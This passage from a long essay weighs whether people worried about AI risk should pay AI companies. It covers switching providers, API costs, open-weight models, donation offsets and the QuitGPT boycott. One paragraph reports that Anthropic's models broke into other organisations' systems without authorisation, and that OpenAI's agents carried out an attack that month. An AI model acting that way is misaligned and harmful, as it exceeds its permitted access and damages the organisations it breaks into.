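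An early investor in Anthropic, apparently Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wrote on LessWrong that uncertainty about whether a grant or investment does good or harm often comes up in his funding discussions. He was sure that the founders would have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. If he is right, even a large early investment changed little, so a $20 monthly subscription probably does little harm, but it also can't do much to help Anthropic win.

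In February and March 2026, people were publicly switching to Claude. A commenter in Laing's thread had "updated positively hugely" on Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and Socrates (2026) wrote in *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* that he switched because of the two companies' values, not their technology. Another person in the thread pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence.

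People have cancelled Claude since then, but the reported reasons have little to do with catastrophe. The complaints in April were about performance. In August 2026 some subscribers left because Anthropic had begun adding a hidden watermark that identifies Claude's text as AI-generated. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) found no evidence that Anthropic was losing a significant number of customers over the change.

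In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation. That is much closer to what worried customers fear than anything OpenAI did in May 2024, yet there seems to be no published account of anyone cancelling Claude because of it. Some people may have cancelled without saying so publicly. Others may have thought that a company which reports its own failures deserves some credit, or may have seen no better alternative, since OpenAI's agents had also carried out an attack that month. By the summer of 2026, customers who wanted to switch to a safer company would have found it hard to find one. They could still pay none of the companies, but they would lose the tools.

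### Asking for rules instead

One commenter on McCluskey's post thought it was bad that the public had to guess which developer was the most responsible. The commenter wrote that switching companies was reasonable, but that it would help more to write to politicians in support of regulation such as SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that legislators were then considering.

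A law binds whichever company is ahead, so it matters less whether customers picked the right one. A single letter to a legislator is very unlikely to change a vote, but a single cancellation is also very unlikely to change what a company does, and writing a letter doesn't require giving up a useful tool. People can also do both.

The companies also lobby on these bills, which is another reason to look at what they do with their customers' money. According to the 2025 post on Anthropic's record, the company worked to weaken SB 1047, objecting among other things to letting the state act before any harm had occurred. The post makes similar charges about the RAISE Act. If the post is right, someone who switched to Claude in June 2024 and also wrote to Sacramento in support of SB 1047 was paying a very small part of the cost of weakening it.

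The same commenter wanted people to design tests to show which models are safe and reliable in use, starting with a set of revealing prompts. These tests can't predict what a company will do with a far more powerful system, but they would give customers better evidence than a founder's reputation does.

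## Using models while giving the companies less

Someone who trusts none of the companies but wants to keep using their models can try to give them less. Besides the monthly fee, a user may give a company conversations to train on, a slightly higher user count to show investors, and free advertising among friends and colleagues. People on the forums have proposed ways to withhold some or all of this, but some money will still reach the companies indirectly. When adekcz (2024) announced a cancellation in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a commenter pointed out that thousands of people in the supply chain of whatever you buy will have subscriptions too.

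### Staying on the free tier

Someone who switches from ChatGPT Plus to the free version gives OpenAI $240 less a year. adekcz told readers to give up the free version too, because their data "might be even more valuable to them than the subscription money".

That is unlikely for an ordinary user. If 500 million people used ChatGPT for free and each supplied $240 worth of data a year, their data would be worth $120 billion, six times OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025. If OpenAI got that much from its free users, it would have little need to show them ads. Someone with rare expertise may supply better data than most, but can also opt out of having their chats used for training. Commenters on *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk*, a LessWrong thread from late 2023, advised turning off the chat history so that OpenAI wouldn't train on the conversations. Dandré, a commenter in Laing's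 2026 thread, also feared that OpenAI could sell personal information from chats, but gave no evidence that it does.

The same thread had a better argument about user numbers. Andreas Jessen, who had no subscription, asked whether to leave the free tier in protest. Laing guessed that losing a user hurts OpenAI more than the saved computing helps it, because the companies are competing for investors. Michael Dickens leaned the same way because he thought usage figures mattered more at the time than gross profit. Ebenezer Dukakis had pointed out that a free user who blocks advertisements adds costs but no revenue, and he replied to Dickens that free users also lower the rate of conversion to paid plans.

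Suppose a company has 1,000 users, 50 of whom pay. One more free user raises the total to 1,001 and lowers the conversion rate from 5% to 4.995%, but 50 people still pay, so an investor who cares only about paying customers would value the company the same. The extra user makes the company look more valuable only if the investor expects some free users to pay later or look at advertisements. Investors probably do expect this, which favours Dickens, but a free user is still worth only a fraction of a subscriber, and may be worth nothing after subtracting the cost of answering their questions. Cancelling a paid plan therefore achieves much more than leaving the free tier.

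The main drawback of using a free version is a weaker model with tighter limits, and people disagree about how much weaker it is. Briefly's summary of the magazine column *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) includes an enthusiast's claim that the free version is more than a year behind the paid one. The column itself calls the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude fine and advises people to pay only if they run into specific frustrations.

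### Paying for each use

A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* suggested in 2024 that people use the API directly, because typical chat use costs far less that way than a subscription. Another commenter thought this was a very effective alternative to cancelling, since the customer keeps most of the benefit and OpenAI loses most of the money. Someone objected that subscribers pay for convenience. The reply was that OpenAI's API playground, a web page for trying out the models, works much like a chat window, though it lacks some of ChatGPT's features.

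Whether the claim is still true depends on how much text a person sends and receives. The companies count text in tokens, pieces of about four characters, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the same prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

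At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a conversation of ten questions would cost 15.6 cents. This assumes that each question is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words, and that the model writes 500 tokens of hidden reasoning, billed as output, before each 500-token answer. The output is then 10,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents. The user types only 1,000 tokens, but the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so the input adds up to 28,000 tokens, which cost 5.6 cents.

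Having one such conversation a day for 30 days uses 840,000 input tokens and 300,000 output tokens, and costs $4.68. At that level of use, someone who switches from a $20 plan to the API pays the company about three-quarters less. The subscription becomes cheaper at about 128 conversations a month, or 43 questions a day, which is roughly 3.6 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens a month.

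| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One conversation a day for 30 days | Conversations a month at which $20 is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.23 | about 2,560 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4.68 | about 128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $9.36 | about 64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $18.72 | about 32 |

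So the 2024 claim is still true for someone who asks a mid-priced model a few questions a day, but not for someone who wants to use the most expensive models every day and whose subscription includes them.

Paying per use also quickly stops saving money when the model reads more than the user types. Both companies charge a cent for each web search, plus the price of the text it brings back. If every question leads to a search that returns four average web pages, the conversation above costs at least 46 cents instead of 16, and the subscription becomes cheaper at about 44 conversations a month. A research paper can take up 125,000 tokens, so asking ten questions about it costs $2.50 in input alone if the model rereads the paper at full price each time. Caching, which charges a twentieth of the normal price for text the system has recently stored, reduces the cost of the ten questions to about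 43 cents, but the user has to know that the setting exists.

Agents use the API far more heavily. The research agents described earlier cost about $4 an hour in API fees, so five hours costs as much as a month of Plus. A heavy user who insists on frontier models may therefore give a company less money by subscribing, as long as the plan's limits allow the same work. Light users get the least for their subscription, so they would save the most by using the API instead.

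### Using only older models

Jacob1 (2025) used ChatGPT heavily for research but agreed with the PauseAI movement, and he worried that his use added to the demand for new models. In *Using Older AI Models as a Form of Boycott*, posted on the EA Forum in July 2025, he asked whether he could use only older models and how much computing power that would take.

The companies decide how long this is possible. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were all available in ChatGPT when he posted, but by early 2026 OpenAI had announced that it was retiring all three from it. Models can last longer in the API, but not indefinitely, and a model with a listed price may no longer be available. Anthropic's price list for November 2026 included Claude Opus 4, although *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), an independent price guide, had given its retirement date as 15 June. Anthropic had also marked Opus 4.1 as deprecated,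 meaning that it plans to withdraw the model.

Using an older model also does very little to reduce what the company gets. A subscriber who picks last year's model from the menu pays the same $20 and still counts as a subscriber. Through the API, an older model can bring the company more money. Anthropic lists Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so a month of the conversations above would cost about $35, compared with $9.36 on the newer and stronger Opus 5.5. Some of the difference may cover computing, since older models tend to be less efficient to run.

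If many customers refused to upgrade, the company would earn less from a new model and have less reason to train the next one. But the company can remove the old model, forcing those customers to upgrade or leave. Anyone who would leave at that point could give the company less by leaving now.

In the late-2023 thread, somebody suggested that a very cautious person could stick to the previous year's models, such as GPT-3.5, because these were even less likely to be dangerous in themselves. The original poster replied that they were worried about helping AI companies, not about the tool being dangerous. Using an older model still helps the company that makes it.

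### Open-weight models and a nonprofit chatbot

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home pays the frontier companies nothing, sends them no data, and doesn't add to their user numbers. The company that released the model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

In late 2023 people were already running Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on Apple computers and on desktops with powerful graphics cards. In February 2026 a commenter under *How do I cancel my ChatGPT subscription?* (2026) recommended two versions of Qwen3.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. At the precision the commenter recommended, one byte per parameter, they need about 27 and 35 gigabytes of memory, so a Mac with 64 gigabytes can hold either. Most people don't own such a computer. Someone who buys one for $2,400 only to avoid a $20 monthly subscription would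 need ten years to recover the money. Buying an Nvidia card instead would send money to one of OpenAI's investors.

The commenter bet that a local model would meet 85% to 95% of a person's needs if they really learned to use it. This is an enthusiast's guess, and the remaining 5% to 15% probably includes the hardest tasks, which are the reason many people pay for frontier models.

Prices give a rough idea of where open-weight models compete. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026, cheaper Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and the middle one by 20%, but left the price of the strongest unchanged. The cuts fit a market where open-weight models can replace the cheaper frontier models but not yet the best ones. OpenAI was also competing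 with Anthropic, though, so open-weight models may not be the only reason for the cuts.

In *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, Dukakis had earlier proposed encouraging this kind of competition. He reasoned that investors will fund OpenAI only if it can charge more than its computing costs, either because its models are uniquely good or because switching is a nuisance for customers. He wanted programmers to write and promote free software that lets a business replace one company's model with another's, and tools that help weaker models produce adequate results. One such program, litellm, already existed, but it had about 13,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while the web framework Django had 80,000.

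He admitted that easier switching might speed up the commercial adoption of AI a little. It could also make the race between AI companies worse. If a company can earn a good profit only from a model that nobody else can match, it has more reason to hurry to build the next one. OpenAI's July price cuts, which did not apply to its strongest model, suggest that this concern is realistic.

People who don't want to run a model on their own hardware can use a company that runs an open-weight one for them. adekcz recommended small firms such as Phind, which used models like Llama to help programmers and didn't have "huge AI ambitions". The boycott campaign QuitGPT suggests Confer, a privacy-focused chatbot. For many people, such services are probably the easiest way to stop paying frontier companies without giving up chatbots.

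But Meta and Alibaba, which make Llama and Qwen, also compete to build stronger AI, and widespread use of their models helps to show that their investments are worthwhile. Some people worried about AI also think that publishing powerful models is dangerous, because nobody can recall them and users can strip out their safety training. An individual user contributes very little to either problem, but the same is true of an individual ChatGPT Plus subscriber.

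In February 2026 Dukakis proposed a nonprofit competitor to ChatGPT that would run open models and donate its surplus to alignment research. People could then pay for a chatbot "without contributing to AI advancement". In 2023 at least one person had already wished for a paid service they could trust not to advance the state of the art.

SamiM replied, "We can even call it OpenAI!" The joke has a point, since OpenAI also began as a nonprofit. But OpenAI needed investors because it was training frontier models, and a nonprofit that only ran other people's models would need far less money and have less reason to change course. SamiM's serious objection was that switching to Claude is cheaper, presumably because somebody would first have to build the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also have to charge more than its costs to have anything to donate, while competing with firms that run the same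 models. A customer could get a similar result by using one of those firms and donating the difference in price.

### Waiting for the fourth generation

One person in the late-2023 thread gave no money to OpenAI and similar companies, but expected open-weight models to stop being good enough. They thought they would have to pay to compete because paid services would soon become so good. They planned to delay paying for as long as possible.

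They defended the plan with some arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI needs four generations of products, starting with GPT-4, to become very successful and profitable, and each generation contributes equally to that success. Someone who starts paying only at the fourth generation withholds 75% of the "mojo" they might have given, which includes both revenue and evidence for investors that another user exists. That person also ends up almost as productive as if they had paid all along, because the fourth generation is so good. They cited Apple as a precedent, claiming that its major products between the first Macintosh and the first iMac had contributed about equally to its later success.

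The 75% figure assumes that a customer's support has the same effect in every generation. There are good reasons to doubt this, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If each generation matters equally but a customer's contribution depends on their share of revenue, early payments count for much more, because the company was smaller. OpenAI's revenue was about 35 times larger in 2026 than in 2023, on the figures given earlier. If each year counts as a generation, a person who pays $240 only in the last year withholds 98% of their possible effect. But later payments may do more harm if each generation is closer to a dangerous system. If a dollar does ten times as much harm in each generation as in the one before, waiting for the fourth withholds only 10%.

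Apple is also a poor example of equal contributions. It nearly went bankrupt in 1997, the year before it released the iMac, and a customer's money probably mattered much more to it then than in a good year. An AI company would also need the money most when investors were pulling back, and a customer can't predict when that will happen by counting generations.

The plan also assumes that payments after the fourth generation are harmless because the company will by then be too successful for one customer to affect. If those payments still matter, waiting has less benefit. Someone who abstains for three years and then pays for ten has withheld three of thirteen years' payments, or 23%.

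Going by the names, GPT-6 is only the third generation, so someone following the plan strictly would still be waiting in late 2026. The claim about productivity leaves out the work they could have done with the models in the meantime. A safety researcher would have gone without them while they went from writing starter programs to running alignment experiments.

The person mentioned earlier also told almost nobody that they used AI, even open-weight models, to avoid adding to the field's reputation for being useful. This secrecy may be the most effective part of the plan, because persuading one friend to subscribe to Plus would cancel out the effect of not subscribing. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* instead recommended speaking up when a boss is thinking of buying subscriptions for a team, and suggesting a company other than OpenAI. For a team of ten at $20 a month each, that would cost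 OpenAI $2,400 a year, though most of the money would probably go to a competitor. The person with the plan didn't claim that it would change much, and called it a way of "squeezing as much dignity as possible from the situation".

### Setting an end date

Another commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* preferred to boycott ChatGPT for a fixed period, perhaps a month. That is a small inconvenience for the user and withholds only $20, but the commenter thought any boycott's signal matters far more than the lost revenue. That might be true of a large public campaign, but one person who stops for a month without telling anyone sends almost no signal, because the company can easily assume they were on holiday.

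A company can also wait for the date to pass. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* proposed letting each person choose the reforms that would bring them back, which gives the company a reason to change. But if the company never makes those reforms, the customer must either stay away for good or go back with nothing gained.

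## Paying and offsetting with donations

Someone who wants to keep a full subscription can also donate to people working to reduce AI risk. The person who asked LessWrong in 2023 whether to pay for GPT-4 planned to give MIRI, a research institute, as much each month as they paid OpenAI. They would think of GPT-4 as costing $40 a month, with half going to AI safety research. One commenter liked the idea because there is presumably some ideal split of the world's money between building AI and making it safe, and such donations move the actual split towards it.

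Ladish chose the same ratio, offsetting $480 of ChatGPT Plus with $240 for MIRI and $240 for GovAI. He picked MIRI for its record of drawing attention to the risk and urging AI companies to be less reckless, and said he hadn't spent long on the choice.

Ladish had no strong view on offsets in general but thought they were somewhat good. People who contribute to a shared problem usually do nothing about it, often because they haven't noticed their own part in it, and setting money aside makes them notice. Because a public offset costs money, it also shows others that the donor cares. Ladish hoped this would help people who share the worry act together. He wouldn't think less of anyone who paid for AI models without donating.

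Daniel Eth asked Ladish why his donation exactly matched his payment. Ladish said he had no principled reason, but called one-to-one a decent Schelling point, meaning an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. He thought any offset was better than none and doubted that rough estimates of the harm would help anyone choose an amount, though he was open to arguments that they would.

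The replies to Ladish's post give limited evidence of how people react to the signal. Akash Kulgod, who had been wondering whether it was ethical to subscribe, found the post useful. But peterhartree wrote that if someone told him they had done this, he would first think they had "taken their eye off the ball", and then worry that they thought it was a good idea to talk about ethical offsetting. His example seems to have appealed to someone who already shared his doubts and put off someone who cares more about priorities. Still, if it persuaded even one other person to give $480 they would otherwise have spent on themselves, it doubled the effect of Ladish's gift.

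### Smaller ratios

In 2024 a LessWrong commenter claimed that donating less than $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk among other things, would offset paying OpenAI $20. The commenter would "happily push a button" that made both payments. For simplicity, they assumed that serving another subscriber costs OpenAI nothing. This makes the claim more cautious, since any real cost would reduce OpenAI's gain. The commenter acknowledged giving no argument for the ratio.

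A commenter replying to Watts on the EA Forum proposed a similar ratio of $1 for every $24, writing that $10 a year to the same fund would "more than suffice" to offset $20 a month. When asked why, the commenter sketched a method that assumes a 1% increase in spending on safety cancels a 1% increase in spending on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Under that assumption, the right donation per dollar of subscription is total safety spending divided by total capabilities spending.

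Dickens's figures, explained below, put safety spending at $30 million to $100 million a year and AI companies' spending at $66 billion. By this method, a Plus subscriber would then need to donate only 11 to 36 cents a year, so $10 is generous. The writer thought the likelihood of a catastrophe made little difference to the answer, which agrees with Neel Nanda's argument that greater danger leaves such ratios unchanged. A much more important assumption is that 1% more safety work cancels 1% more capabilities work, and nobody has evidence on that.

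The same writer suggested that AI companies add a checkbox for subscribers who want all of their money to go to safety research. Watts said this would certainly get him to pay $20 a month. But a company that received $1 million this way could cut $1 million from its planned safety budget, leaving its total safety spending unchanged. The checkbox would make a difference only if the subscribers who ticked it paid more than the company had already planned to spend on safety.

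A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ladish's post doubted there was anything to offset, because product income might make OpenAI less dependent on short-term venture funding and so less reckless. This resembles the earlier argument that a profitable company has less reason to hurry, and has the same weakness.

### Dickens's model

Dickens made the only detailed estimate in October 2025, using Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers. His model multiplies two quantities. One is the extra spending that a dollar of subscription leads to. The other is the donation needed to cancel the harm from each dollar that AI companies spend:

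donation per $1 paid = (extra valuation per $1 of revenue × extra spending per $1 of valuation) × (cost of cancelling the industry's harm ÷ the industry's yearly spending)

With middle values, a dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation by $7, the typical multiple for a start-up in 2025. The company raises capital equal to 5% to 20% of its valuation, so at 10% it gets another 70 cents to spend. That is about one part in 94 billion of the $66 billion Dickens expected AI companies to spend in 2026.

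The last step is to estimate the cost of canceling all the harm those companies do. Dickens assumed that spending 10 to 100 times as much on AI safety would be enough, which comes to between $300 million and $10 billion a year, with a middle value of about $1.7 billion. One 94-billionth of $1.7 billion is a little under two cents.

Dickens called this cost the hardest number to estimate and wrote that he had "no clue" what it was. He suspected a hundred times as much alignment research wouldn't be enough by itself, so he assumed some of the money would go to policy, advocacy, and getting AI companies to spend more on safety. He also had to assume that money alone can make AI safe, an assumption he called clearly false.

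The model doesn't require estimates of the probability of extinction or the share of a company's spending that goes into training new models, both of which are difficult to determine. But its first two steps rest on a strong assumption that is easy to miss. They multiply valuation per dollar of revenue by capital raised per dollar of valuation. Valuation cancels out, leaving capital raised per dollar of revenue. The model therefore assumes that a company with 1% more revenue raises 1% more capital. People who think the companies already have all the money they want would disagree.

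The model also leaves out the subscriber's own dollar. The company can spend that dollar, minus the cost of serving the subscriber, on top of whatever it raises from investors. Counting the full dollar would increase the extra spending from 70 cents to $1.70, and the donation from just under two cents to about four and a half.

### A mean of 87 cents and a median of six

Dickens's model gave a mean of $0.87 in donations for each dollar of subscription, but a median of $0.06. Both figures would result if, for example, the right donation were $0.06 in nine of ten equally likely cases and $8.16 in the tenth. The mean would then not be the right amount in any of the ten cases.

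Multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce this pattern, because the result is very large when they are all high. If Dickens's results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for such products, a donation of 87 cents would be more than enough in about seven cases out of eight. In one case out of twenty, the donor would need to give more than $2.70.

| Proposal | Donation per $1 paid | Donation per year of Plus |
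|---|---|---|
| LessWrong asker and Ladish, 2023 | $1.00 | $240 |
| LessWrong commenter, 2024 | under $0.05 | under $12 |
| Reply to Watts, 2025 or later | $0.04 | $10 |
| Dickens's mean, 2025 | $0.87 | $209 |
| Dickens's median, 2025 | $0.06 | $14 |

The guesses from 2024 and from the reply to Watts are close to Dickens's median, but neither came with a worked calculation, so they don't independently confirm it.

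For a donor who wants to cancel the *expected* harm, whether the mean is the right figure depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a dollar of subscription certainly does one unit of harm, but a dollar donated to safety work is equally likely to prevent ten units or about half a unit. The donation needed is 10 cents in the first case and $1.90 in the second, which averages $1. But a donated dollar prevents about 5.3 units on average, so 19 cents is enough to cancel the expected harm.

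So Dickens's mean is too high if he is mostly uncertain about how much good money spent on AI safety does, but right if he is mostly uncertain about how much harm a payment does. The number he was least sure of, the cost of offsetting the industry's harm, depends on both.

### Checking the model by hand

The ranges in Dickens's text don't produce his results. Middle values give about two cents, a third of his six-cent median. The highest values (a valuation of 36 times revenue, 20% of it raised in capital, and $10 billion to cancel the harm) give $1.09. With that maximum and a six-cent median, the mean could be at most 58 cents.

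His code must therefore allow values outside these ranges. Squiggle normally treats a range as covering 90% of the possibilities, which leaves some room for higher values. But applying that rule to the ranges in the text, with a valuation multiple centred on 7 and reaching 36, still gives a mean of only about four and a half cents. The code presumably uses a much wider range for at least one number. For example, a range of about $200 million to $160 billion for the cost of cancelling the harm reproduces both his mean and his median. That is a reasonable range for a number he has no clue about, but it means the 87 cents comes mostly from possibilities his text doesn't describe.

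His figure for industry spending also doesn't match his assumptions. He listed fundraising of $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI, a total of $63 billion. He assumed that these companies account for half of AI spending and that the money lasts 18 months. That implies $126 billion over 18 months, or $84 billion a year, but he used $66 billion. Using $84 billion would lower his mean to about 68 cents and his median to about five cents, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

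OpenAI's $110 billion round in February 2026 was about $5.50 for each dollar of its annualised revenue for 2025, almost eight times Dickens's middle value of 70 cents. If the money lasts 18 months, OpenAI will spend $73 billion a year from that round alone, more than he allowed for the whole industry. That would be a steep but not absurd increase from its 2025 costs, which were reportedly $34 billion. If OpenAI's share of the industry's fundraising is the same as in his figures, the industry will spend about $231 billion a year.

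Higher industry spending lowers the donation needed per dollar if the cost of cancelling the harm stays the same, because each dollar is responsible for a smaller share of the harm. But an industry that spends three and a half times as much probably does more harm. In the last row of the table, the assumed cost of cancelling the harm rises in proportion to spending.

| Assumptions | Extra spending per $1 paid | Cost of cancelling the harm | Industry spending per year | Donation per $1 paid |
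|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's middle values | $0.70 | $1.7 billion | $66 billion | $0.018 |
| The same, with spending corrected | $0.70 | $1.7 billion | $84 billion | $0.014 |
| Top of every range | $7.20 | $10 billion | $66 billion | $1.09 |
| 2026 fundraising, same cost | $5.50 | $1.7 billion | $231 billion | $0.041 |
| 2026 fundraising, higher cost | $5.50 | $6.1 billion | $231 billion | $0.144 |

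With 2026 figures, offsetting a year of ChatGPT Plus therefore takes a donation of roughly $10 to $35. The $5.50 figure is probably too high for a single extra dollar of revenue, because investors in February were paying for growth they expected over many years.

Dickens may also have underestimated what a small donor can achieve. His model treats each donated dollar as doing the average amount of good, though he noted that a donor's money might do more or less. In a small field, the next dollar usually does more good than the last dollar of a huge expansion. If each doubling of safety spending brings the same progress, the next dollar does about four times as much good as the average dollar in a tenfold expansion, and about 21 times as much as in a hundredfold one. The donation needed to offset a subscription would shrink by the same factors.

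Dickens decided to donate an extra $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar he pays for Claude, because his model wasn't precise and one-to-one is a round number. This is more than most of these calculations require, and it would still be enough if the middle estimates were too low by a factor of ten. Matching dollar for dollar would be expensive for someone on a $500 plan. They would need to donate $5,220 a year by Dickens's mean estimate and $360 by his median.

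### Whether safety groups need money

These calculations all assume that donations to AI safety achieve something. TheoC, replying to Ladish, thought that alignment research lacked ideas, talented people and infrastructure much more than money. If so, OpenAI can use $240 to speed up its work more easily than a safety group can, and donating a dollar for every dollar spent isn't enough to offset the payment.

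The best reply comes from Ben Garfinkel, who said GovAI was funding-constrained. It hadn't yet secured enough money to keep operating at its current size for the next couple of years, though he thought it probably would. Ladish had heard from MIRI's staff that MIRI wasn't badly short of money but could use more. His two gifts of $240 may therefore have done quite different amounts of good.

People have also questioned whether AI safety is short of talent. In *jenba's quick takes*, the career coach jenba objects to AI safety organisations that tell applicants they desperately need people and then reject almost all of them. jenba has coached more than 70 people who want to move into the field, and says these rejections leave many of them dejected. An organisation can need a few people with rare skills and still reject most applicants, so the rejections don't prove there is no shortage. But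 some organisations may be turning good applicants away because they can't pay or supervise them, and more money would help with that.

Another worry is that large funders already pay for the best projects. If a foundation would have covered a group's budget anyway, a $240 gift leaves the foundation with $240 more for something else. The gift then does as much good as whatever the foundation spends that money on, which is probably less than the donor hoped for but still some good.

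In its November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, directed readers to an article by two of its leaders on why AI safety and security need more philanthropic funding. It would have had little reason to do so if it had run out of good projects to fund. Some groups also can't take money from the largest funders, or those funders won't support them. At least one of these groups has told small donors that this makes their gifts especially valuable, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

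Donors who aren't persuaded can offset with their time. A commenter on the 2023 list of arguments about boycotting ChatGPT suggested counting any good work as an offset, just as a talk on veganism might offset a flight. A November 2025 post in Dickens's newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, called writing to one's representatives a "worthwhile and neglected intervention". An hour spent writing to a legislator could plausibly do more than a $14 donation.

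### Whether to tie the gift to the payment

Someone who judges acts only by their results should give money wherever it does the most good. If they think that is malaria prevention, paying for ChatGPT is no reason to send $240 to an AI safety group instead. Ladish raised this objection himself and thought it was decently good, but he didn't give up offsets, because a public offset might also help people coordinate.

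The objection makes little practical difference to many people in this debate, because AI risk is already their main cause. Seven weeks after his offset post, Dickens (2025) focused on AI policy and advocacy in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, so his offset and his ordinary donations could go to the same organisations.

It matters more whether the donation is new money. Dickens had given a lot to AI safety the year before, none of it as an offset. If he had just relabelled $240 of those gifts, safety groups would have been no better off and Anthropic would still have had his subscription. Because he gave an *extra* $240, paying and donating together was better than doing neither, if his estimate is right. But he could also have cancelled Claude and donated $480. A subscriber who offsets can show that paying for a model does no harm on balance, but still has to argue that the tool is worth its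 price to show that paying is the best use of the money.

Neel Nanda thought that tracking harms this small "causes a lot more stress than its worth", and that donations to the Long-Term Future Fund matter far more than whether someone pays for ChatGPT. peterhartree made a similar point about time, calculating that at $500 an hour, Ladish could spend about 58 minutes on the decision before it cost him more than the $480 he was donating. David Reinstein replied that Ladish was also thinking it through for other people's benefit, and that if his time was that valuable, his insight into such questions might be part of the reason.

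In another EA Forum discussion, JGWeissman defended small offsets as a way to stop feeling guilty about minor harms, separate from a person's serious efforts to do good. This suits someone who would otherwise worry about a $20 subscription every month. The exact ratio then doesn't matter, since the donation only has to be large enough to satisfy the donor.

The danger of offsetting is that a person who feels a $10 donation has settled the matter may upgrade to a $200 plan without thinking about it again. Ladish expected the opposite, that offsets would make people notice the harm they contribute to. Either effect seems possible.

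### Harms that a donation can't cancel

Dickens left open whether offsetting is acceptable at all, or whether people should follow a rule against doing harmful things even if they make up for them afterwards. Most people accept such a rule for serious wrongs. For example, it would be wrong to break a stranger's arm and then pay for two other people's operations, even though fewer people would end up injured.

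That case is so clear partly because the person with the broken arm gets nothing from the operations. Offsetting meat has the same problem, because a gift to a group that campaigns against factory farming doesn't help the chicken the donor has already eaten. But a payment to OpenAI, if it does any harm, slightly raises a risk that everyone faces, and a donation that works lowers the same risk for the same people. If the amounts match, nobody is in more danger than before. Offsetting the payment is closer to emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and paying someone to remove a tonne.

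But nobody can check whether a gift to MIRI lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, whereas an engineer can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide. A donation that looks sufficient on average could also fail in the cases the donor fears most. If alignment turns out to be extremely hard, bringing dangerous systems closer does a lot of harm, and an extra dollar of alignment research may achieve very little. Someone with this worry has a reason to give to groups that try to slow or regulate AI development, as Ladish did with half of his money, because extra time is most valuable when the problem is hard.

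The argument for offsetting won't persuade people who refuse to pay because they want no part in what the companies are doing. If they paid and then donated, they would still have taken part.

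## Cancelling together: organised boycotts and QuitGPT

A person who cancels ChatGPT Plus on their own takes $240 a year from OpenAI, and hardly anyone notices. If 10,000 people cancel together, each still takes only $240, but journalists may report it, investors might notice so many subscribers leaving in the same month, and the company can learn what would bring those customers back.

The LessWrong commenter who favoured a month-long boycott in June 2024 wanted it to have all of these advantages: a well-known person or organisation to lead it, a plan for recruiting people and reaching the media, and a list of specific grievances to present to OpenAI. The commenter hoped somebody suited to organising it would read the comment, but nobody on the forum seems to have taken up the idea.

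Also in 2024, the EA Forum user Remmelt argued that OpenAI was easier to hurt than it looked. It was on course to lose $5 billion that year, and Microsoft had become reluctant to cover such losses after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman. OpenAI therefore needed new cash from investment firms at least every ten months. Remmelt thought the company would fail if groups with different complaints worked together against it. Even forced cuts might make investors doubt the whole industry, and campaigners could use the slump to get laws passed. Remmelt's examples of useful action included speaking out, demonstrating a model's faults, informing officials, suing and donating, but not cancelling a subscription.

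OpenAI did depend on investors, but they kept funding it. The $110 billion it raised in February 2026 was 22 times the loss that was supposed to endanger it. Frequent fundraising makes a company vulnerable only if investors are already hesitant when the pressure comes.

### From a donation to the Pentagon

QuitGPT started outside the forums in early 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes its founders as a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers. They were angry that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. They also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

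The campaign spread mainly through social media. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit for tech whistleblowers, the organisers say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. The actor Mark Ruffalo promoted the boycott to his followers. QuitGPT had most of what the LessWrong commenter had wanted: one target, specific grievances, famous supporters and a plan for publicity. But it had no end date, and its grievances had nothing to do with extinction.

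A dispute over military AI then gave the campaign its biggest boost. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human oversight. On 27 February, after Dario Amodei refused to drop the exceptions, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

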